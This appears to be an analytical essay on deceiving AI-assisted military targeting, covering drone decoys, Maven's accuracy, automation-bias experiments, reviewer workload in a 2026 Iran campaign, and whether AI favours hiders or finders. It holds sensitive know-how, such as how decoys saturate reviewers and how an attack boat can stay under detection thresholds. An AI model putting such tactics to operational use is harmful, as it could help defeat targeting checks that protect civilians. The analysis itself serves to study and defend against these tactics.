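If Russia attacks with 60 Shaheds at $50,000 each and 40 Gerbera decoys at $2,500 each, the decoys add $100,000 to an attack that would otherwise cost $3 million. Russia pays about 3 per cent more, and Ukraine has 67 per cent more targets to shoot down.

Any drone that Ukraine lets through to save ammunition might be armed. A shot is worth taking if it costs less than the chance that the drone is armed multiplied by the average damage an armed one would do. If that damage is $200,000, a shot is worth up to $120,000 when 60 per cent of the drones are armed, but only up to $20,000 when 10 per cent are. The lower figure rules out a $100,000 missile but not a cheap interceptor drone. Decoys therefore give the defender more reason to find cheaper weapons than to stop shooting. A defender who is short of ammunition also has to consider what each shot could stop if it were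 saved for later that night.

Even a defender who could pick out every decoy might not be able to ignore them. Some carry up to 5 kilograms of explosives, according to The Washington Times. Others carry cameras that reveal the positions of air defences, including the crews that shoot at them. Rushton reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia has enlarged the Gerbera into an attack drone with a range of 1,200 kilometres and a 25-kilogram warhead. Software trained to recognise and ignore Gerberas might let this version through.

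Russia also makes some Shaheds look more dangerous than they are. A few have carried real R-60 air-to-air missiles since late 2025, and others now carry mock-ups. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* that every interceptor unit will want to destroy such an "important" target. The Shahed is still a real threat, so an interceptor that hits one isn't wasted, but several units may chase the same one while other drones get past.

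The British officials thought the decoys were also meant to tire Ukrainian crews by giving them more work. The decoys' effects on the crews and on the attacks themselves are both hard to measure. Anokhin's figures show that hits rose from about 6 per cent of attack drones in January 2025 to 29 per cent in December. He credits several improvements, including better resistance to jamming and live video links, but thinks the most important factor is the constant large number of drones, which uses up air defences.

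Shaheds did worse in the largest attacks, which usually include a higher proportion of decoys. In four combined drone and missile attacks in December 2025, hits amounted to between 8 and 20 per cent of the attack drones, well below the month's average. One might expect the opposite if decoys protected the Shaheds around them, but this is weak evidence against decoys, because drones in large attacks often fly deeper into Ukraine, and Russia uses them partly to exhaust the defences before its missiles arrive. The attack with the largest share of decoys, 54 per cent, also had the highest hit rate of the four. A fair test would compare attacks on the same city with similar numbers of Shaheds and missiles but different numbers of decoys.

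## What changes when people check the machine's findings?

Decoys that never draw a missile can still take up the time of the people who check the software's reports. When those people see only what the software flags, as in Zhang and colleagues' scenario, checking makes decoys harder to use but does almost nothing against concealment.

Suppose a decoy fools the software with probability 0.8 and, when it does, fools the human reviewer with probability 0.2. It succeeds 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of the time. If paint hides a real tank from the software with probability 0.8, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, however good the reviewer is, because the reviewer never sees the pictures in which the software missed the tank.

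A decoy therefore has to look like a tank to the people who check the software's findings as well as to the software, so a pattern like the one on the turtle would seldom be enough. Paint that hides a tank can be garish, as long as the software misses the tank.

### A day with 10,000 images

Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer software is probably better, but these figures are adequate for the example that follows. The other numbers in the example are invented.

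An army collects 10,000 images in a day, and 100 of them show a rocket launcher. The software finds 60 of the launchers and also flags 4 per cent of the other 9,900 images, which is 396 false alarms. Two reviewers work on separate images and spend two minutes on each, so together they can check 480 in an eight-hour shift. They recognise 84 per cent of the launchers they see and reject all the ordinary false alarms.

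The deceiver can respond by putting decoys in 400 of the empty scenes. The software accepts 80 per cent of these decoys, and the reviewers accept 20 per cent of those they check. Alternatively, he can conceal his launchers so that the software finds only 30.

| | No deception | 400 decoys | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 456 | 760 | 426 |
| Images checked | 456 | 480 | 426 |
| Launchers confirmed | 50 | 32 | 25 |
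| Decoys approved | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Launchers nobody looked at | 40 | 62 | 70 |

The decoys take up so much of the reviewers' time that they never check 22 launchers the software had found. More than half of the targets they do approve are false. Checking the highest scores first would help only if decoys scored lower than launchers, and a convincing decoy may not.

Concealment leaves the reviewers with nearly two hours to spare between them, but nothing prompts them to open the other 9,574 images. Doing so would also seem a poor use of their time. On the day without deception, an hour spent on flagged images confirms about three launchers, while random checks of unflagged images would take more than nine hours to find one. A commander who wants targets today will choose the flagged images. Images that scored just below the threshold would be a better place to look than a random selection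 of unflagged ones, unless the concealment works so well that images of hidden launchers score close to zero.

### Do reviewers correct the software or follow it?

The example assumes that reviewers are equally alert to every decoy, but a box on the screen already suggests that a target is there. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to act on a wrong report, which helps a decoy, or fail to act because the system raised no alert, which helps a hidden target.

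In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested the first kind of error on 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

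On the easier images, wrong AI advice made cadets switch to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill. These rates understate the advice's influence because they include trials in which people had already misidentified the aircraft and so had no right answer to abandon. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the real trials were equally accurate, wrong advice made cadets abandon about 11 per cent of their right answers and civilians about 35 per cent.

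Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, and their practice score was barely better than guessing.

The reported rate at which both groups rejected correct AI advice, about 45 per cent of trials, is probably far too high. It would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust, but the number of trials used to calculate it matches the number of all easy trials with AI advice. The rate therefore seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

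The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when testing was described as still under way. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, which it would be if testing predicted accuracy. In the experiment it did not, so the reassuring description alone made bad advice more persuasive. They also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. Reviewers may therefore be less watchful for the few decoys that get past a very good detector.

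A drone experiment produced a much larger effect. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had 17 people watch a virtual landscape from a drone. As each object came into view, the software marked it red if it judged it a target and blue if not. Participants knew the software made mistakes, and had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer.

In dim light, the average participant was right only 43.5 per cent of the time when the marker was wrong. The researchers combined the answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. These teams scored 99.0 per cent with correct markers and 42.6 per cent with wrong ones, so adding reviewers did not protect against an error the software had suggested to all of them. Weighting the votes by signals from each person's brain raised the score with wrong markers to 68.3 per cent. The best individual would have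 scored 82.6 per cent, but an army would not know in advance who that was.

Late answers counted as misses, so a score below 50 per cent does not prove that people were obeying the marker. Because every object had a marker, there is no unaided score for comparison. Even so, the gap between 99 and 43 per cent is too large to dismiss.

The two experiments may have had different results partly because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the drone watchers saw the marker first. Targeting software that draws a box around each object it detects also shows reviewers its answer first. Showing them the bare image first might make them harder to mislead, though it would take longer.

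Neither experiment used working image analysts, which probably matters. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care. Evidence was much weaker in the three that gave experts a realistic task, and all four studies that found no bias did the same. (The survey's groups add up to ten studies with bias, not nine, but the pattern is clear enough.)

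Experts also differ in how much they accept from a machine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used AI to help find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. By one measure, they took up a median of 46 per cent of what the AI offered, but individuals ranged from 10 to 78 per cent, and some accepted its false positives.

Almost all of this evidence concerns wrong reports, so it applies to decoys. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people overlook things when the software reports nothing, and neither could Baker and colleagues, because they marked every object.

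### When would a person notice?

According to the sleep study, people cope better than software with out-of-distribution cases. A truck in zebra stripes is such a case. A person would be unlikely to miss it in a picture, but this helps only if the picture reaches someone.

Sometimes the software fails only partly, as when Zhang and colleagues' detector boxed a jeep correctly but labelled it a building. Reviewers who receive every box can correct the label at a glance, but those who receive only the boxes labelled as vehicles will miss the jeep, just as if the software had never found it.

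People are least useful against a decoy that exploits a weakness they share with the software. A good inflatable tank looks like a tank to both, and reviewers are also at a disadvantage because they expect to find tanks on a battlefield. To reject the decoy, they need information that the detector did not have, such as a thermal image or a photograph from the week before, and time to examine it.

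### Speed in the 2026 Iran campaign

In March 2026, less than two weeks into the war in Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, and added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

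Both statements can be true, but the faster the software produces targets, the more people an army needs to review each one as carefully as before. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Each decision may have taken longer, since many people can review targets at once and planners may have approved some of them before the war.

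The number of staff greatly affects how long people can spend checking each target. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in one American corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have about 14 minutes for each target. With 2,000 people, each target would get 24 hours of staff time. These are not the staffing figures for Iran, but they show how cutting staff can reduce checking.

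Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. Klare reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Maven also identified the best-placed unit to strike each target and proposed munitions and directions of attack. A reviewer may therefore receive a complete plan, which is harder to reject than a doubtful photograph.

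The pressure may continue even when the pace slows. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Reviewers might have more time for each new find, but a commander who is short of targets may be less willing to give up a doubtful one. None of these statements shows that reviewers in Iran approved a decoy.

The campaign's best-known error seems not to have involved deception. On 28 February, missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

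Press accounts differ on what caused the school strike. O'Connor mentions outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. A second check helps little if it relies on the same record as the first. Semafor points out that reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

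Central Command has since changed its procedures. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target but cannot correct the databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. Here the software checks what people have recorded, which reverses the usual arrangement.

### Could a deception turn weapons on civilians?

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, see deception as another reason to ban them. An enemy can mislead a weapon's sensors, sometimes in ways no person could perceive, and the weapon may attack the wrong target before anyone notices the mistake. Some enemies might welcome a strike on a hospital because it would discredit the weapon's owner. A successful disguise could also endanger civilians. If an army gives its tanks the heat signature of buses, the other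 side may reset its weapons to attack anything that looks like a bus.

A favourite example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the warning.

People who check a machine's findings can be deceived too, as the history of decoys shows, and they can be wrong when the machine is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

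Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect them to be more accurate than people, but the early use of AI in targeting offers little evidence for this. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the Americans introduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, and people were still making the decisions.

People can review a machine's findings instead of replacing it, which weakens the reply that humans make mistakes too. A bus that the software mistakes for a launcher is a false positive, just like a decoy, and where people review the software's reports, both the software and the reviewer must make the mistake before anyone fires. If the software makes it 50 times, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors leave 10 buses in danger, while reviewers who approve whatever they see leave all 50 in danger. A rule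 that only required a person's approval would allow either outcome. To protect the people on the buses, the rule would also have to give reviewers enough time and a source of information other than the software's own.

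## Does machine perception favour the side that hides or the side that finds?

Better sensors would give reviewers more information for checking a machine's findings. Some strategists expect sensors and AI to improve until armies can hardly hide. Others expect the same technology to help deceivers at least as much as it helps the side trying to find them.

Around 2000, Admiral Bill Owens was already predicting that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone" (Geist and Blumenthal 2019, *Military Deception*). Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, wrote that hiding would become "far more difficult, if not impossible" (quoted in Corn 2026, *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*). His stronger claim, that "there will be nowhere to hide", applied only once armies had further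 technologies such as quantum sensors.

### Why AI might help the hider

Geist and Blumenthal base their case on the generative adversarial network, in which one model makes false pictures, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. The same technique could produce false radar or radio signatures. A deceiver can also measure his own tanks as often as he likes, while the observer has to work from incomplete and possibly false data.

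A hypothetical "fog of war machine" would be software that plans decoys, false radio traffic and the placement of real equipment so that neither people nor AI can make sense of the scene. It could also add signs of forgery to genuine radio traffic, so that an observer trained to spot fakes would reject real signals.

This argument leaves out feedback. The false pictures improve because the second model scores every attempt, but a deceiver can't see the scores from an enemy's detector and has to train against a substitute. Observers can also easily study some real equipment. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used pictures from the public web to test recognition of seven types of camouflaged vehicle, including the T-90 and Leopard 2 tanks. But most were close-ups taken from the ground, so they would be less useful for training a drone.

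RAND developed the hider's case in a January 2026 report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). The report compares quantity with quality, hiding with finding, central with local command, and cyber attack with cyber defence. It recommends that the U.S. military use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which leaves local units to decide how to carry out their orders. Geist is one of the seven authors, so the report is not independent support for his earlier argument.

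ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how AI could coordinate swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move real forces while no satellite is overhead, and deliberately reveal some real units to add to the confusion. The observer then has to combine reports from many sensors into one picture. Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

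If software detects 40 similar vehicles in one picture and 40 in the next, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to pair them. A standard method finds the best pairing quickly without trying them all. Matching vehicles across three or more pictures at once is much harder, and no known method is efficient in every case.

But this result describes the worst case. If the vehicles are a kilometre apart and can move only 100 metres between pictures, just one pairing is plausible. To make the problem hard, the deceiver has to crowd real vehicles and decoys together or move them while nobody is looking. The observer also may not need a perfect answer.

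A stronger argument in the RAND report is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have, as in the earlier case of the warhead hidden in one of many balloons.

RAND's argument for mass partly undermines its argument for decoys. RAND calculates that 950 cheap drones would beat 300 advanced jets, even if each jet were nine times as effective as a drone. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, which multiplies a force's quality by the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500. An attacker with that many cheap weapons could strike every possible target, including the decoys.

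Nobody has publicly shown a fog of war machine misleading an enemy's software. Corn writes that armies are rapidly developing and using generative AI to create false signatures, but he describes no case in which one worked. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a deception that worked on people. In January 2025, at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, he made a fake radio call for help from a trench that either side might have held. Two Russian soldiers came out to check, which revealed that the Russians held it. Although he founded a company that makes decoys, he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He thinks a false signature may work when it is new, but that software trained on confirmed fakes will then recognise it.

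### What repeated pictures reveal

The best argument that machine perception favours the finder is that a decoy has to keep behaving like the real thing. Suppose a real launcher stays put on 70 per cent of days, while a dummy never moves. Each day without movement multiplies the odds that the object is real by 0.7. If the odds start even, the probability that it is real falls to 41 per cent after one day and 8 per cent after a week.

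The deceiver can remove this evidence by moving the dummy on 30 per cent of days, as Ukrainian crews move parts of their false Patriots. This takes people, vehicles and fuel, so the dummy costs more than its purchase price. He could instead keep the real launchers still, but then they could not escape an attack.

More frequent pictures make it harder to use decoys or to move unseen. One picture a day shows where things are, but one every ten minutes may also show whether fuel lorries visit them, which could help tell real equipment from decoys. RAND's idea of moving between satellite passes works only if the gap is longer than the move, so a 20-minute move is possible in a six-hour gap but not in a ten-minute one.

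Extra sensors can reveal what a decoy is made of. An ordinary camera records only three colours, and two materials can match in all three while reflecting light differently at other wavelengths. *HyperCOD* (2026) uses images with 200 narrow wavelength bands to find camouflaged objects that an ordinary camera might miss. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) lists disguised targets among the things such cameras can expose. These cameras could help distinguish painted canvas from painted steel, but only if the surfaces differ, and a dummy and a tank under the same netting would look much more alike.

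### How well does software see through a disguise?

No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often software can tell a military decoy from the real thing. The closest test is a simulation of the reverse problem, in which an attacker disguises an explosive boat as a harmless one. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats this way, and some attack boats have carried dummies that make them look crewed.

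In *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a camera on shore identifies the type of boat and radar measures its movement. Software then flags a boat that does not move like others of its type. Reifschneider set the limits using a week of ship-tracking data from the American coast. The software flags a boat that looks like a pleasure boat if it travels faster than 21.9 knots or approaches the protected site at more than 10.9 knots.

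He took recorded approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part with a simulated attack. The table shows results for apparent pleasure boats that began the attack within four nautical miles.

| Path of the attack | Speed | Closing speed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight in | 10 knots | 10 knots | 27% |
| Straight in | 20 knots | 20 knots | 94% |
| 60 degrees off the direct line | 20 knots | 10 knots | 27% |
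| The same, then straight in for the last nautical mile | 20 knots | 10, then 20 knots | 92% |
| 70 degrees off the direct line | 30 knots | 10 knots | 99% |

A boat heading 60 degrees off the direct line closes at half its speed, so at 20 knots it stays under both limits. The 27 per cent figures are best read as false alarms, because they depended on the harmless boat's movements before the simulated attack began. When a boat held the 60-degree course from 12 nautical miles out, the software flagged one run in 30, but the trip took 70 minutes, about twice as long as a direct one. Turning straight in at the end exposed the boat, but the median warning was only half a minute.

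The software also flagged 12.3 per cent of genuine pleasure boats. If 200 genuine boats approached a port each day, it would raise about 25 false alarms daily. With one real attack a month, the guards would face about 740 false alarms for each attack.

These results come from simulated movement and transponder records, not radar tracks of real attacks. But they show how an observer could test a suspected decoy by checking whether it behaves like a launcher, and how a deceiver who knows the limits could stay within them.

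Reifschneider's tests of adversarial patches favour the finder more clearly. In 420 digital attempts, a patch on the hull never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. It hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but the boat would still appear on radar, and the mismatch would raise an alarm. The tests used only a few dozen pictures for each detector, so they do not rule out a better patch.

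Software has also become good at finding some camouflaged vehicles. For *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put three kinds of camera on a drone to record near-infrared colours, heat and polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate). The software ran a separate detector on each camera's images and compared the results. It reached an average precision of 82.7 per cent, although the vehicles filled no more than 0.03 per cent of the image, or a patch about 26 pixels across in the near-infrared camera's images.

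Their collection contained 3,726 sets of images but only five kinds of camouflaged vehicle, so the score may not hold for unfamiliar ones. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6 per cent accuracy at recognising vehicles in thermal images from as far as 5,000 metres, but recognition was harder at distances unlike those in the training images. Neither result shows that the software would reject a heated dummy.

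### China prepares to do both

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a target. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), a Defense One article, describes a plan in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, to attack data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Attacks on data include using coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the signature of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from striking data centres to flooding the battlefield with electronic noise that enemy computers must process.

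Flooding is probably least useful against an enemy with large data centres. It may work better against a drone with a small onboard computer, or against the people who review the software's reports.

In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force seemed to have wiped out the Red Force's artillery. As Blue's guns began to move, the controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and simulated the signatures of whole units. Blue had revealed its own positions by firing at them.

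Singer and Graham write that the decoys tricked Blue's AI-assisted targeting, but they do not say how many decoys the software accepted or whether officers had doubts. The losses were simulated, and organisers can arrange an exercise to teach a lesson. The exercise is good evidence that Chinese units practise deceiving such systems, but weak evidence that they could deceive an American one.

Chinese forces and researchers also work on detecting decoys. In 2023 an air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from false ones, and a 2024 Chinese study proposed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys. Chinese doctrine therefore does not imply that Chinese planners expect the hiding side to win.

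PLA Daily has also warned commanders against relying too much on technology. It recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from software. Later commentary proposed war games in which instructors can see when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and ask them why.

Such training could go too far, because an exercise full of decoys may teach officers to overrule the software more often than they should in a war with few decoys. Suppose officers overrule 60 per cent of the software's wrong findings and 10 per cent of its right ones. If the software is right 90 times in 100, they correct 6 errors but reverse 9 right answers, and accuracy falls to 87 per cent. If deception has cut the software's accuracy to 60 per cent, they correct 24 errors and reverse 6 right answers, and accuracy rises to 78 per cent.

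### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides could both be right, because predictions that armies will have nowhere to hide are mostly about concealment, while Geist and RAND place much of their confidence in decoys and false signals. Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues that small units must learn to deceive because drones and other sensors have made hiding insufficient. An earlier article in the journal (2025) describes an American general's work on electronic decoys that "raise the noise floor" around friendly forces, making real signals harder to pick out.

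They also use different standards of success. Owens wanted commanders to see everything important, and a few good decoys are enough to prevent that. An attacker with thousands of cheap drones can succeed while knowing much less. A hider may need to confuse the finder for only a day, but a finder who watches for a month can use evidence that builds up slowly.

Layton's phrase "find and fool" favours neither side, because he expects armies to use AI for both. He also developed separate plans for sea, land and air, since combat differs so much between them. The balance between hiding and finding probably differs too, because an attack boat has to cross open water to reach its target, while a launcher in a wood can stay still.

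More armies now have software that an enemy would want to deceive. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) report in *The Data Is the Target* that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions, as the United States has done with Maven. Each of these armies will both hide its own forces and look for the enemy's, so the useful evidence comes from particular contests between decoys and sensors.

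| What to measure | Result that favours the finder | Result that favours the hider |
|---|---|---|
| Software's response to new decoys placed among real vehicles | It rejects most decoys and few real vehicles | It accepts the decoys, or rejects many real vehicles too |
| Share of strikes that hit decoys | It falls and stays low as the software improves | It rises again with each new design |
| Cost of keeping a decoy convincing for a month | It approaches the cost of running the real vehicle | It remains a small fraction of that cost |
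| Effect of more frequent pictures | Observers identify decoys before attacking them | Moving the decoys cancels the advantage |

An army could run the first test on its own training grounds, as long as the people who built the software had never seen the decoys. The second test is harder to run because the attacker often cannot inspect the wreckage, and the defender can but has good reason to keep the answer secret.
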